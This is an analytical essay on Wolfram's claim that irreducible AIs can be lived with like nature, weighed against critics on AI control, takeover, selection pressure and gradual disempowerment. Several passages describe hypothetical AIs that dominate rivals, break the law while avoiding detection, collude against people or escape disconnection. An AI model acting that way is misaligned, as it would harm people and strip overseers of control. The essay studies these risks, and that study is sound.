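# Stephen Wolfram's argument that we can coexist with AIs as we do with nature

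## What is computational irreducibility, and what does it imply about controlling AI?

Stephen Wolfram trained as a physicist, founded the software company Wolfram Research and created the mathematics program Mathematica. He has studied the behavior of very simple programs for more than forty years. He argues that people have always lived among natural processes they can neither predict nor control, so a world run largely by AIs that nobody fully understands would be familiar and need not end in catastrophe, though he says catastrophe is possible.

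Wolfram is responding to the claim that advanced AI could end humanity. In the usual version, developers build a system far more capable than people, its goals turn out to differ from what they intended, and by then nobody can stop it. Wolfram told Mangu-Ward, in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, that the people he talks to range from those who expect AIs to "eat us all" to those who think AIs are stupid. His own position starts from an idea about computation in general.

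### One rule with a shortcut and one without

A process is computationally irreducible when nobody can in general find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. Cellular automata are the standard illustration. In an "elementary" cellular automaton, each row consists of black and white cells, and a fixed rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. Those three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading a rule's eight outputs as a binary number.

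Under rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Starting from a single black cell, this draws a pattern of nested triangles, but a formula gives the colour of any cell without running the rule. Let t be the step and x the position counted from the centre. If t+x is odd, the cell is white. If t+x is even, its colour is C(t, (t+x)/2) mod 2, where C is the binomial coefficient (an entry in Pascal's triangle) and 1 means black. At step 5 and position 3, the coefficient is C(5,4) = 5, which is odd, so the cell is black. At position 1 it is C(5,3) = 10, which is even, so the cell is white. The coefficient doesn't have to be calculated, because C(t,k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. For a cell a million rows down, this means comparing two twenty-digit binary numbers, while running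 the rule can take hundreds of billions of cell updates.

Rule 30 looks barely different. The new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), which means it is black if either the left cell is black or at least one of the centre and right cells is black, but not both. Starting from one black cell, the pattern has regular stripes on its left side and looks disordered elsewhere, and nobody has found a formula for it. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered 30,000 dollars for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps of work. The first billion cells of the column show no repetition, and 500,025,038 of them are black.

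All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a project page on the first of the three. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column can settle permanently on one colour, but all longer repeating patterns remain undecided. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one family of easy shortcuts. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory would need at least 8,191 states to produce the middle column from the binary digits of the row number, lowest digit first, whereas two are enough for the middle column of rule 90.

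The question about the nth cell matters most here because proving that the answer is "yes" would rule out a large shortcut. (It would still leave room for a big speed-up, since running the rule directly takes on the order of n² cell updates.) Without that proof, the irreducibility of Wolfram's favourite example is a well-supported conjecture. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld surveyed the elementary rules in 2004 in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They knew of only one that had been proven irreducible, rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can.

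### Why Wolfram expects irreducibility almost everywhere

Wolfram bases this generalisation on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which says that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computation. If the principle is true, a brain or a supercomputer cannot do more sophisticated computation than rule 30 or a storm, so predicting either system's behaviour takes roughly as many steps as the system itself goes through.

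This thesis is unproven. In *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, a retrospective on his 2002 book, Wolfram conceded that "It might not be true" and that rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a hurricane does. As evidence for the thesis, he cites rule 110 and a Turing machine with two states and three colours in *What Is Ruliology?*. Both are tiny systems capable of any computation. They are decent evidence that the threshold for full computing power is low, but weaker evidence about "almost all" systems. They also show only what a system can compute from a suitably chosen start, which tells us little about how hard the system is to predict from its actual start.

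The principle applies to machine predictors as well as human ones. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes an experiment in which Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution, then had it continue new ones. The network got the simple stretches right but the complicated ones only vaguely right. This is what we would expect from the principle, though one small network cannot establish a limit for all AI.

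Wolfram also argues that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", which are features that can be predicted by a shortcut even though the whole process can't. His example is the cellular automaton rule 73, which produces a complicated pattern from one black cell, but with black cells only in blocks of odd length. How much anyone can guarantee about an AI depends largely on which features of its behavior can be predicted this way.

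### Programs that work until they don't

In July 2026, Wolfram applied these ideas to software in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, using Turing machines small enough that he could check every possible one. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape. At each step, a small table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which of a few internal states comes next. Wolfram put a number n on the tape in binary and looked for machines that leave n+1 on the tape when they finish.

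One three-state machine gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 14, but at 15 it wrongly gives 20. A four-state machine is right for every input up to 62, so anyone who had checked only the first sixty would have called it correct, but at 63 it wrongly gives 72.

A simpler machine that first fails at 7 shows the cause. To add one, the head sweeps left, carrying a digit where necessary, and then returns without changing anything. But when the input ends in 111 in binary, the head makes a few extra moves on the way back and overwrites digits that were already right. The numbers 15 and 63 are also all 1s in binary (1111 and 111111), so a tester who understood carrying would have tried them early. Other failures in the essay are harder to guess. One machine produces only even numbers until input 32, where it gives 9, and another answers every input normally until 151, where it loops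 forever.

*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) argues that no rules can guarantee an AI will "never do anything bad" if its behaviour or that of its surroundings is computationally irreducible. Passing tests cannot guarantee this either, because the next input may still produce a surprise. Nor can establishing more facts about the system, because in general it would take infinitely many to exclude every surprise. The only systematic way to rule out surprises is to keep the system reducible, but then it "can't make use of the full power of computation". On Wolfram's account, power and predictability therefore trade off against each other, and people who want the full benefit of AI have to accept some surprises.

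Wolfram argues in his essay on bugs that if you could foresee everything a program will do, you could write down the answer and never run it. That is true of the complete output, but people who want safety rarely need to predict all of it. A programmer can know that a sorting program always returns its list in order without knowing what is on the list.

### What unpredictability leaves provable

Wolfram's essay contains a good counterexample to the pessimistic reading. Among cellular automata that double their input (start with a block of n coloured cells, end with 2n), he found one whose interior looks disordered. It takes about 9n steps to settle, with random-looking fluctuations, and those numbers don't rule out a failure at some very large n. But he showed that it never fails. The pattern has an outer rind that only ever stays put or moves left, so the pattern cannot spread. The cells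 inside the rind follow elementary rule 122, which never dies out once it has started, and the rind could stop moving for good only if the interior died out. The pattern therefore always settles at 2n cells.

Wolfram also gives formal proofs by mathematical induction for all 17 two-state Turing machines that compute n+1. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs in a finite number of lines, which testing cannot do. He expects such proofs to become arbitrarily long as programs grow. He may well be right about programs in general. Undecidability results also concern programs in general, since they rule out a single procedure that gives the correct verdict on every possible program. But an engineer needs a verdict on only one program, and can choose to write one that is easy to check. For example, if the machine that gave 9 instead of an even number had a last step that overwrote the final binary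 digit with 0, every output it produced would be even, whatever it computed before that step.

Statistical guarantees are available as well, even for rule 30. If the starting row is random, with each cell black or white at even odds, then every later cell is black with probability exactly one half, as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) points out. The reason is short. Take the leftmost starting cell that can affect the cell in question and flip it while holding the others fixed, and the later cell always flips too. (The theorem covers random starts only, so it does not settle the prize question about the single black cell.)

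Coarse description is another way around irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would track the blocks exactly from every possible starting state. Rule 146, for example, looks random up close. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a steady rate. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a reduction of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, a figure they repeated in their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

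The figure of 240 overstates how much became predictable. It counts every rule with an exact coarser version, even if that version is nearly as complicated as the original. One reduction of rule 110, for example, keeps 63 of 64 block types. Another reduces rule 110 to a rule that immediately turns everything white, but only by tracking a block that can never appear after the first row. The search found no coarser version for the other 16 rules, including rule 30. The two physicists suspected that they had just run out of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, did find 56 more reductions between elementary rules by using a faster search and larger blocks, though they had no way to prove the list complete.

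Applying these results to AI safety raises a further problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld could use any coarse description that worked, but someone responsible for an AI needs to know whether it will cause serious harm, and nothing ensures that this question falls in a pocket of reducibility. Harm also depends on what the rest of the world does with the AI's output, so it matters that Wolfram included the surroundings in his claim. Also, training produces a neural network's inner mechanism, and nobody writes it with a proof in mind. Wolfram likens such systems to "trained wild animals".

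His conclusion therefore looks strong for a trained network acting in an open world, where nobody should expect a proof that it will never do harm. But it does not extend to every property of every AI, because limits on what a system can connect to, or how long it can run, are much closer to the even-number case. Irreducibility also doesn't determine how often surprises occur, so a system without a guarantee might fail on one input in a hundred or one in a trillion.

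### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

In 2023 Wolfram doubted that computational irreducibility applied very much to AI systems. He wrote that in most neural networks data "ripples once through the system" from input to output, which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. He saw a possible exception in ChatGPT, which feeds the text it has produced back in as input before producing more. He suspected that this loop made some version of ChatGPT formally capable of any computation, but he thought that in practice it was doing almost exclusively shallow work.

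That practical judgement is now out of date. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents repeatedly act and read the results, so the loop Wolfram treated as a technicality is now normal. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes around 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within 88 hours. The depth of a single pass doesn't usefully limit a computation like that. By Wolfram's own criterion, his warning fits the systems of 2026 better than the ones he was writing about. But a loop is necessary for irreducibility, not sufficient. Rule 90 repeats its step forever and stays perfectly predictable, and nobody has shown that a typical chain of AI reasoning is irreducible.

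Long chains of steps also give overseers chances to catch harmful ones. Irreducibility prevents overseers from predicting an agent's actions faster than the agent takes them, but they can still check each proposed action before it takes effect, or rehearse the whole task in a sealed copy of the environment. Both methods work only if the checker can recognise a harmful step, and a rehearsal covers only the parts of the world that somebody has copied.

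## Why does Wolfram think we already live with systems like this?

In his March 2023 essay, Wolfram expects AIs to make more and more of the world's decisions because they will be cheaper than people, do better in tests, or handle decisions that come too fast for people to make. Things will then be "just happening" and nobody will quite know why. He thinks people already know this experience from living with nature.

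His reasoning, the coexistence argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural processes such as the weather are in effect computations, and many of them are irreducible. People can predict some of their features but can't foresee or command them as a whole.
2. People have lived with these processes all the same, by relying on the features they can predict and by building a civilisation to which most surprises do no lasting damage.
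3. AIs that use the full power of computation will be irreducible too, so people won't be able to foresee or command them as a whole either.
4. AIs will resemble nature in the respects that made it possible to live with nature.
5. Conclusion: people can expect to live with AIs, roughly as they live with nature.

Wolfram's argument depends on a premise he doesn't spell out, that AIs will resemble nature in the respects that matter. Being hard to predict is not enough of a resemblance, since storms, dice and civil wars are all hard to predict but not equally easy to live with.

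Wolfram offers some support for this. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but they can predict its pressure and temperature, because those are averages over many molecules. Wolfram expects people to observe AIs in the same coarse way and to find overall laws much like large-scale laws of nature, or perhaps like psychology. That may well happen, but averages of this kind don't rule out disasters, since the atmosphere also follows laws of pressure and temperature and still produces hurricanes.

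Even without that premise, the argument answers the common worry that we couldn't exist in a world run by forces we don't understand. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future* (2023) reports a talk on 9 November 2023 in which he imagined someone raising this worry and replied that "we've been there before". That seems historically right to me, since for thousands of years farmers had no idea why the rains failed and still had lives worth living.

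Anyone who thinks living among such forces is intolerable in itself has to explain how we already live with nature. But Wolfram's comparison doesn't address more specific fears, such as the fear that AIs will take control.

### The differences Wolfram admits

Wolfram's full essay qualifies the comparison between AIs and nature. He writes that people and their ancestors have been "co-evolving" with nature for billions of years, and have acquired bodies, senses and habits of thought that let them deal with it. These work by exploiting pockets of reducibility, which are regularities that make parts of nature predictable. Someone catching a ball, for instance, relies on thrown objects following regular paths. People haven't evolved anything similar for AIs, and Wolfram expects AIs to be much less predictable than nature until people find such regularities in them. This is a large concession because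 it counts directly against the idea that AIs will resemble nature in the respects that matter.

Wolfram thinks the search for those regularities has gone slowly. In a livestream, Wolfram (2026) called the results of interpretability research (attempts to work out what happens inside a neural network) "extremely unconvincing". He compared a trained network to a stone wall built from whatever rocks were lying around. Asking why the network gave a particular answer is like asking why the wall has a bump in it. He doesn't think anyone knows how to prove even that a network trained to tell cats from dogs will never call an elephant a dog. He says progress "needs a science breakthrough". He thinks his own methods have the best chance of producing one, but he doesn't yet know how.

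Wolfram's example of sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons and swaps that put a list in order, is more encouraging than he makes it sound. The most efficient ones look random, but people can still prove that they always work, as they can for his disordered-looking automaton that doubles its input.

Wolfram also expects large-scale surprises, "maybe some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age". He grants that people feel safer with other people in charge. Nobody can prove that a human leader won't do something crazy, but a leader will at least suffer some of the consequences.

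He also resists the distinction that people choose how to build AIs but not the laws of nature. Drawing on his Physics Project, an attempt to derive physics from simple computational rules, he argues that the laws people perceive depend on what kind of observers they are. And choosing an AI's underlying rules doesn't mean choosing how it will end up behaving. But builders also choose whether to build a system and what to connect it to, which people can't do with the weather.

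Wolfram argues that people should arrange their "way of life" around the AIs. He thinks this may matter more than new science, since much of the predictability of modern life comes from how people have built their surroundings. In Galveston, Texas, for example, a hurricane killed at least 6,000 people in 1900. The city then built a seawall and raised the ground behind it, and a comparable storm in 1915 killed far fewer.

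A seawall keeps the sea out, but Wolfram expects AIs to run much of civilisation's infrastructure, so they would already be inside any such barrier. People could keep some systems free of AI, or keep manual controls for power and water, but each precaution gives up some of the speed and low cost that led them to hand over the decisions. If a lot of unpredictability remains, Wolfram suggests, people may return to older ideas about fate, or come to see AIs as something like the Greek gods, who fought among themselves and occasionally affected mortals, sometimes for the worse.

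### What has changed since 2023

Wolfram had already given a simpler, more cheerful version of this argument in his Northeastern talk. He said that people have found "niches" in nature, that hurricanes occasionally happen, and that when AIs do "some crazy thing" people will respond by building more science. In his 2024 interview with Mangu-Ward, he left nature out and kept to the trade-off between power and predictability.

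Wolfram kept comparing AIs to nature after his November 2024 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity. According to TWiT's *Stephen Wolfram on the Future of Machine Learning*, a summary of a 2025 podcast episode, he imagines civilisations of AIs existing alongside the human one, much as nature is "off doing all kinds of complicated things".

That May, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asked what would become possible for brains or AIs with far more neurons than people have, and whether people could even imagine understanding it. The comparison with weather is little help with these questions. He put a cat at about 100 million neurons and a person at about 100 billion, and asked about a mind with 100 trillion. The last would have about 1,000 times as many neurons as a person, who has about 1,000 times as many as a cat.

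In February 2026, Wolfram discussed successors to humanity with the interviewer Daniel Faggella. The show notes to The Trajectory's *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a “Successor” Exist?* mention his familiar view that nature may compute in ways as sophisticated as the human mind. They also attribute to him the claim that goodness and suffering may not be meaningful concepts outside the present human context. If so, an AI's sophistication gives people no reason to expect it to treat them well.

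Wolfram's most recent version of the argument, from a livestream on 12 June, is also the most relaxed. Asked whether AI agents would have their own sovereign countries, Wolfram (2026) said that they are in a sense "both inevitable and irrelevant", because AIs already do a great deal that people don't care about, while the AIs that matter to people are much more "humanized". But a process can still harm people who don't care about it, just as earthquakes killed people who had never heard of tectonic plates.

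Threats of punishment keep people in line because people care what happens to them, and Wolfram doubts that AIs do. So in that livestream he also suggested cutting a harmful AI off from society, in a kind of "AI prison", whatever it may feel about that. He wasn't sure, but he thought this might also lead AIs to behave better.

The central claim has therefore stayed the same, and Wolfram reissued the 2023 essay as an ebook in 2026 with its part headings unchanged. But the remedy of disconnecting a harmful AI is new. In 2023 he described a civilisation of AIs that runs by itself under rules people had once agreed on, and said people would have to accept it as it is and adapt. Being able to disconnect a harmful AI would make people safer than that, but it also makes AIs less like nature, since nobody can disconnect a hurricane. The remedy works only if people notice the harm in time, can tell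 which AI is responsible, and are able to disconnect it.

### What a record of survival is worth

Wolfram concedes that nature could wipe people out. But he has "the feeling" that the natural world is close enough to equilibrium that nothing too dramatic will happen, accidents from space aside. The numbers support this expectation.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If natural causes have the same probability p of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − p)^200,000. If p were 1 in 14,000, this chance would be less than one in a million, so p is almost certainly lower. If p were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so p is probably lower than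 that too. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* originated gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

Survivorship bias could make this record misleading. People can only look back on a history in which their species survived, so they would find an unbroken record even if they had just been lucky. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall examined this bias and judged it unlikely to affect their limits. Their estimates also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, which are based on evidence that includes many extinct species.

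They add that no similar guarantee covers risks our ancestors never faced. AI shows how much this matters. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by December 2026 people had lived with systems of that kind for four years. By the same arithmetic and the same one-in-ten standard, surviving for four years rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 44 percent. Even that weak limit assumes a constant risk, when the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022. (This is no evidence that the risk is high. The record is just too short to say much.)

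Survival is also a low standard for coexistence. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people within about five years, and famines recurred for most of recorded history. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, although even a very low yearly risk can add up to this over such long periods.

Wolfram's two examples of natural surprises are a hurricane and an ice age. A hurricane is fast but local, so help can come from outside. An ice age affects the whole planet but takes thousands of years to arrive, so people have time to move. Disasters that are both fast and global are rare in nature, and the best-known one, the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs, is among the accidents from space that he sets aside. Software can reach the whole world in hours, so an AI disaster could be as fast as a hurricane and as widespread as an ice age, and people have very little experience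 of living with that.

### Coexistence from the other side

The novelist Neal Stephenson, quoted in TidBITS's *From Animals to AI* (2025), makes a similar argument that people have always lived with intelligences that aren't human. Animals are in some ways a better comparison than weather, since they have aims of their own. But people have long been more capable than animals, and the relationship has been rather different for the animals.

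Moa were giant flightless birds that lived in New Zealand for millions of years, through ice ages and volcanic eruptions. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300, and within about two centuries the moa were extinct. The settlers had no hostility toward the moa, but they hunted them for food and burned the forest the birds lived in. The moa's long survival gave no indication of how they would fare once humans arrived.

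The wider pattern of extinctions supports Wolfram's worry about co-evolution. Large mammals survived better in Africa, where they had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for millions of years, than in Australia or the Americas, where humans arrived as skilled hunters. A common explanation is that African animals had time to adapt as human hunting improved, though changes in climate probably account for some of the losses elsewhere. People have had little time to adapt to AIs, just as the Australian and American animals had little time to adapt to humans.

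Some species, such as cats, dogs and rats, have done very well among humans, because people either liked having them around or couldn't get rid of them. So the moa's extinction is evidence that coexistence with a more capable newcomer can fail, but not of how likely it is to fail with AI. The comparison is also loose because moa didn't build the settlers or have any say in what the settlers wanted.

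Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, accepts much of what Wolfram says about complex software but draws the opposite conclusion. In a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he argued that people could not control a general superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity combined. He said that keeping one safe would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes and even if someone hacks it. He said complex software doesn't work like that, so he wants a permanent ban on creating superintelligence rather than a pause.

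Both men therefore deny that anyone can guarantee a complex system will never go wrong. They disagree about how bad the worst failure would be. If it resembles a hurricane, people can rebuild and learn from it, as Galveston did, and demanding a system that never fails is asking too much. But if a single failure could be final, people might have no chance to use what they learned from it. Irreducibility can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns how hard a process is to predict, not how much damage it can do.

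Yampolskiy's ban would leave ordinary AI in place, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Someone could accept Wolfram's picture for AIs that people can disconnect and still agree with Yampolskiy that nobody should build an AI that people can't disconnect.

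## Would many AIs keep one another in balance, and would that protect people?

The most worrying AI that nobody can disconnect is one that keeps improving itself until it dominates everything else, which Wolfram calls an "apex intelligence". In his 2023 essay he argues that irreducibility rules this out, because some other program will exceed any given achievement, so no computational system can be best at everything. He concludes that there will inevitably be an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner, and he expects them to reach an equilibrium eventually.

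### Why no program is best at everything

Wolfram's example is running time. For any limit, say a trillion steps, some Turing machine runs longer and still halts. One such machine counts past a trillion and then stops.

A stronger version is less obvious. Among Turing machines with two symbols and four states, started on a blank tape, the longest run that ever ends takes 107 steps. With five states, the record is 47,176,870. As the number of states grows, the record eventually overtakes every function that a computer can calculate. (If a program could calculate a ceiling for it, you could find out whether any machine halts by running it up to the ceiling, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.)

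So Wolfram's premise is right about running time and other achievements that have no upper limit. But some achievements have one, such as skill at noughts and crosses, where no program can beat perfect play.

The step from this premise to an ecosystem is much weaker. Only finitely many AIs exist at any time, so there can be a strongest one among them even if a stronger one is always possible. In the same way, any written list of numbers has a largest entry, although there is no largest whole number. The program that would beat the strongest existing AI may not have been written. If it does get written, the strongest AI may write it, and could then use it to improve itself.

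An AI also doesn't have to be best at everything to dominate. Horses run faster than people and dogs have a better sense of smell, but people largely control how both animals live.

Wolfram concedes that an ecosystem of AIs may emerge only in the long term, and that the current tendency to centralise AI is dangerous in the meantime. He expects centralisation to pass, but we can't infer from irreducibility when it will. A later balance among AIs wouldn't protect people if a dominant AI had already wiped them out.

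He also worries that AIs will pick up a "drive to win" from humans, who evolved through a long struggle, and that they may direct it against people. To counter this, he proposes an "AI constitution", a set of principles that people choose for AIs to follow. Ideally people would write it in a precise computational language, with examples for the fuzzy terms, and different groups might adopt different versions. It would override any competitiveness the AIs had inherited until they reached equilibrium. But Wolfram says nobody could foresee all the consequences of such a constitution. Human legal systems can fix a law that turns out badly, but AIs running on their own would have no way to recognize that a bad result was a bug.

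### What happens when small programs compete

In June 2026 Wolfram published *Games between Programs*, an essay on which programs win when they play simple games against each other. It offers a small test of what happens between unequal opponents, though it isn't about AI safety.

In each round of the main game, two players each choose one of two moves. The first player scores +1 if the moves match and −1 if they don't, and the second player scores the opposite. Each player is a finite state machine, a program with a few internal states and no other memory. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines which state comes next. There are 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three, so Wolfram could play them all against each other.

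The best two-state machine averages about 0.151 against the other two-state machines, winning roughly 58 percent of rounds. The best three-state machine averages 0.593 against the same opponents, winning about 80 percent of rounds.

Wolfram then evolved a ten-state machine by making random changes and keeping those that didn't lower its score against the two-state machines. The resulting machine beats all 22 of them, winning every round after some initial ones. It also averages 0.603 against the 956 three-state machines, although Wolfram hadn't evolved it against them. Different opponents push it into different groups of states, so it has something like a separate strategy for each kind of opponent.

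The ten-state machine is still not an apex in Wolfram's sense. Anyone who knows how it works can build a machine with at most ten states that beats it in every round. The new machine keeps track of which state the old one is in and makes the move that doesn't match. The same method works against every finite state machine, so Wolfram's premise is exactly true in this game. But that doesn't protect the 22 two-state machines, which still lose to the ten-state machine.

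Competition comes closer to balance when the opponents are equals. Wolfram started with two identical four-state machines and mutated them in turn, keeping any change that didn't lower the changed machine's score. The lead passed back and forth between them. People would not stay evenly matched with AIs for long, because AIs can improve much faster than brains can.

A stronger player's advantage depends on the type of game too. Wolfram also tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can gain by cooperating. Against two-state machines, the best two-state machine averages −0.866 and an evolved ten-state machine averages −0.73 (closer to zero is better). That advantage is much smaller than in the matching game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Weaker players may therefore do tolerably well if their interests don't conflict too sharply with those of stronger ones.

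These games leave out a lot. A winning machine doesn't grow, whereas a company that wins can buy more computers. Losing machines never disappear, and there are no bystanders. Wolfram says that such contests are typically irreducible, and that systematic wins usually come from a pocket of reducibility that works against a certain type of opponent. A large enough program can also carry a "customized substrategy" for each of a small set of rivals. He mentions competition between AIs only as one area where the details may differ, and he doesn't claim that competing programs settle into a balance.

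### How an ecosystem could harm people

Several writers have argued that a world of many AIs could go badly for people even if no single AI wins. None of the works below addresses Wolfram, but they are relevant to his hope that an ecosystem of AIs would be safer.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AIs because they meet its three conditions: they differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can and also commit some profitable crimes. It will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Over many rounds of copying, this favours AIs that spread at people's expense, even if no person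 or AI intends that.

If Hendrycks is right, AIs that followed Wolfram's constitution strictly would keep losing ground to those that followed it loosely, whether or not they had inherited any drive to win. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and predicts "an ecosystem of competing AIs" that people may struggle to control.

One objection is that people do much of the selecting. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and most customers want an AI that does what they ask. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI spread, but replies that seeming useful does too, and that companies will check less as months pass without a mistake. So his argument is strongest where customers can't tell good work from bad or where the harm falls on someone else, and weaker where courts can make crime unprofitable.

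*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI tries to take it and every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Companies and governments serve the public partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and most governments depend on their citizens' taxes. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AIs can do all this work, institutions can thrive without people, and those that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't.

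Their closest precedent is a state that is funded by oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, so it is better evidence for acting early than for waiting.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions keep each other in line can also spread damage between them, as when the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people have money again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies, governments and AIs could all be in balance with one another while ordinary people had no influence over any of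 them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is fair, but it does little to help Wolfram's argument, because he himself pictures AIs running most of civilisation.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to some enthusiasts for rapid AI development who say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines AIs, far beyond any that exist, that can surround the Sun with solar collectors, and asks how much energy they would give up by leaving a gap for Earth.

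Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at distance d, so it receives πR²/(4πd²), or (R/2d)², of the Sun's light. R is about 6,400 kilometres and d is about 150 million kilometres, so the fraction is roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, which he puts at 170 billion dollars. The same fraction of that fortune is 77.18 dollars. Arnault won't send you that money just because he would never miss it.

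People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. This shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that trading with people is more profitable than taking what they have. People's work also might not earn enough to support them. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but that work often no longer covered the cost of their hay.

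Yudkowsky stresses that his argument shows only that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect people from AIs that don't care about them. An AI that cared even slightly about people might well leave the gap, since it would lose so little light. But having many AIs doesn't in itself protect people. If one wants all the light, people need another that is willing and able to stop it.

### Can rival AIs protect people?

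Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think many AIs can keep one another in balance if people build the right institutions. They call the idea of a single godlike machine mind "almost certainly wrong", on the grounds that intelligence has always grown through groups. They want governments to have AIs with distinct values that check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government, and are checked by them in turn, as in the American constitution's separation of powers. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, while a court's AI might review the risk assessments that the executive branch relies on.

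This plan is better than waiting for an equilibrium because people would design the checks and hold some of the posts, but there is less evidence for it. Evans and colleagues report that AI models trained only to reason accurately start to simulate debates between different points of view, and that encouraging these debates improves their answers. That is a good reason to value disagreement, but a debate inside one model can't show that separate AIs with real power would restrain each other.

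Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more detailed case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He criticises a scenario in which the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, because it gives that AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus detectors in people's buildings.

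Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would bring the number down to about one or below, and outbreaks would tend to die out. An engineered disease could be worse, but Buterin argues that the defence needn't be perfect, because a powerful AI might not attack at all if the attack had a high chance of partly failing.

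Buterin's argument holds only if the leading AI does not control everyone's local defences and cannot hack them all at once or persuade people that they don't need any. He concludes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants the technology spread widely enough to prevent that. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in June that the best models anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small by most standards, but how safe it is depends on what the leader could do in four months.

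Hendrycks, too, thinks that a coalition of AIs may be the best defence against a selfish one. But he says it would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people. Whether one AI could become that strong depends partly on how concentrated the industry is.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration in AI in August with a standard index that adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of the most advanced models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would score. But advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them.

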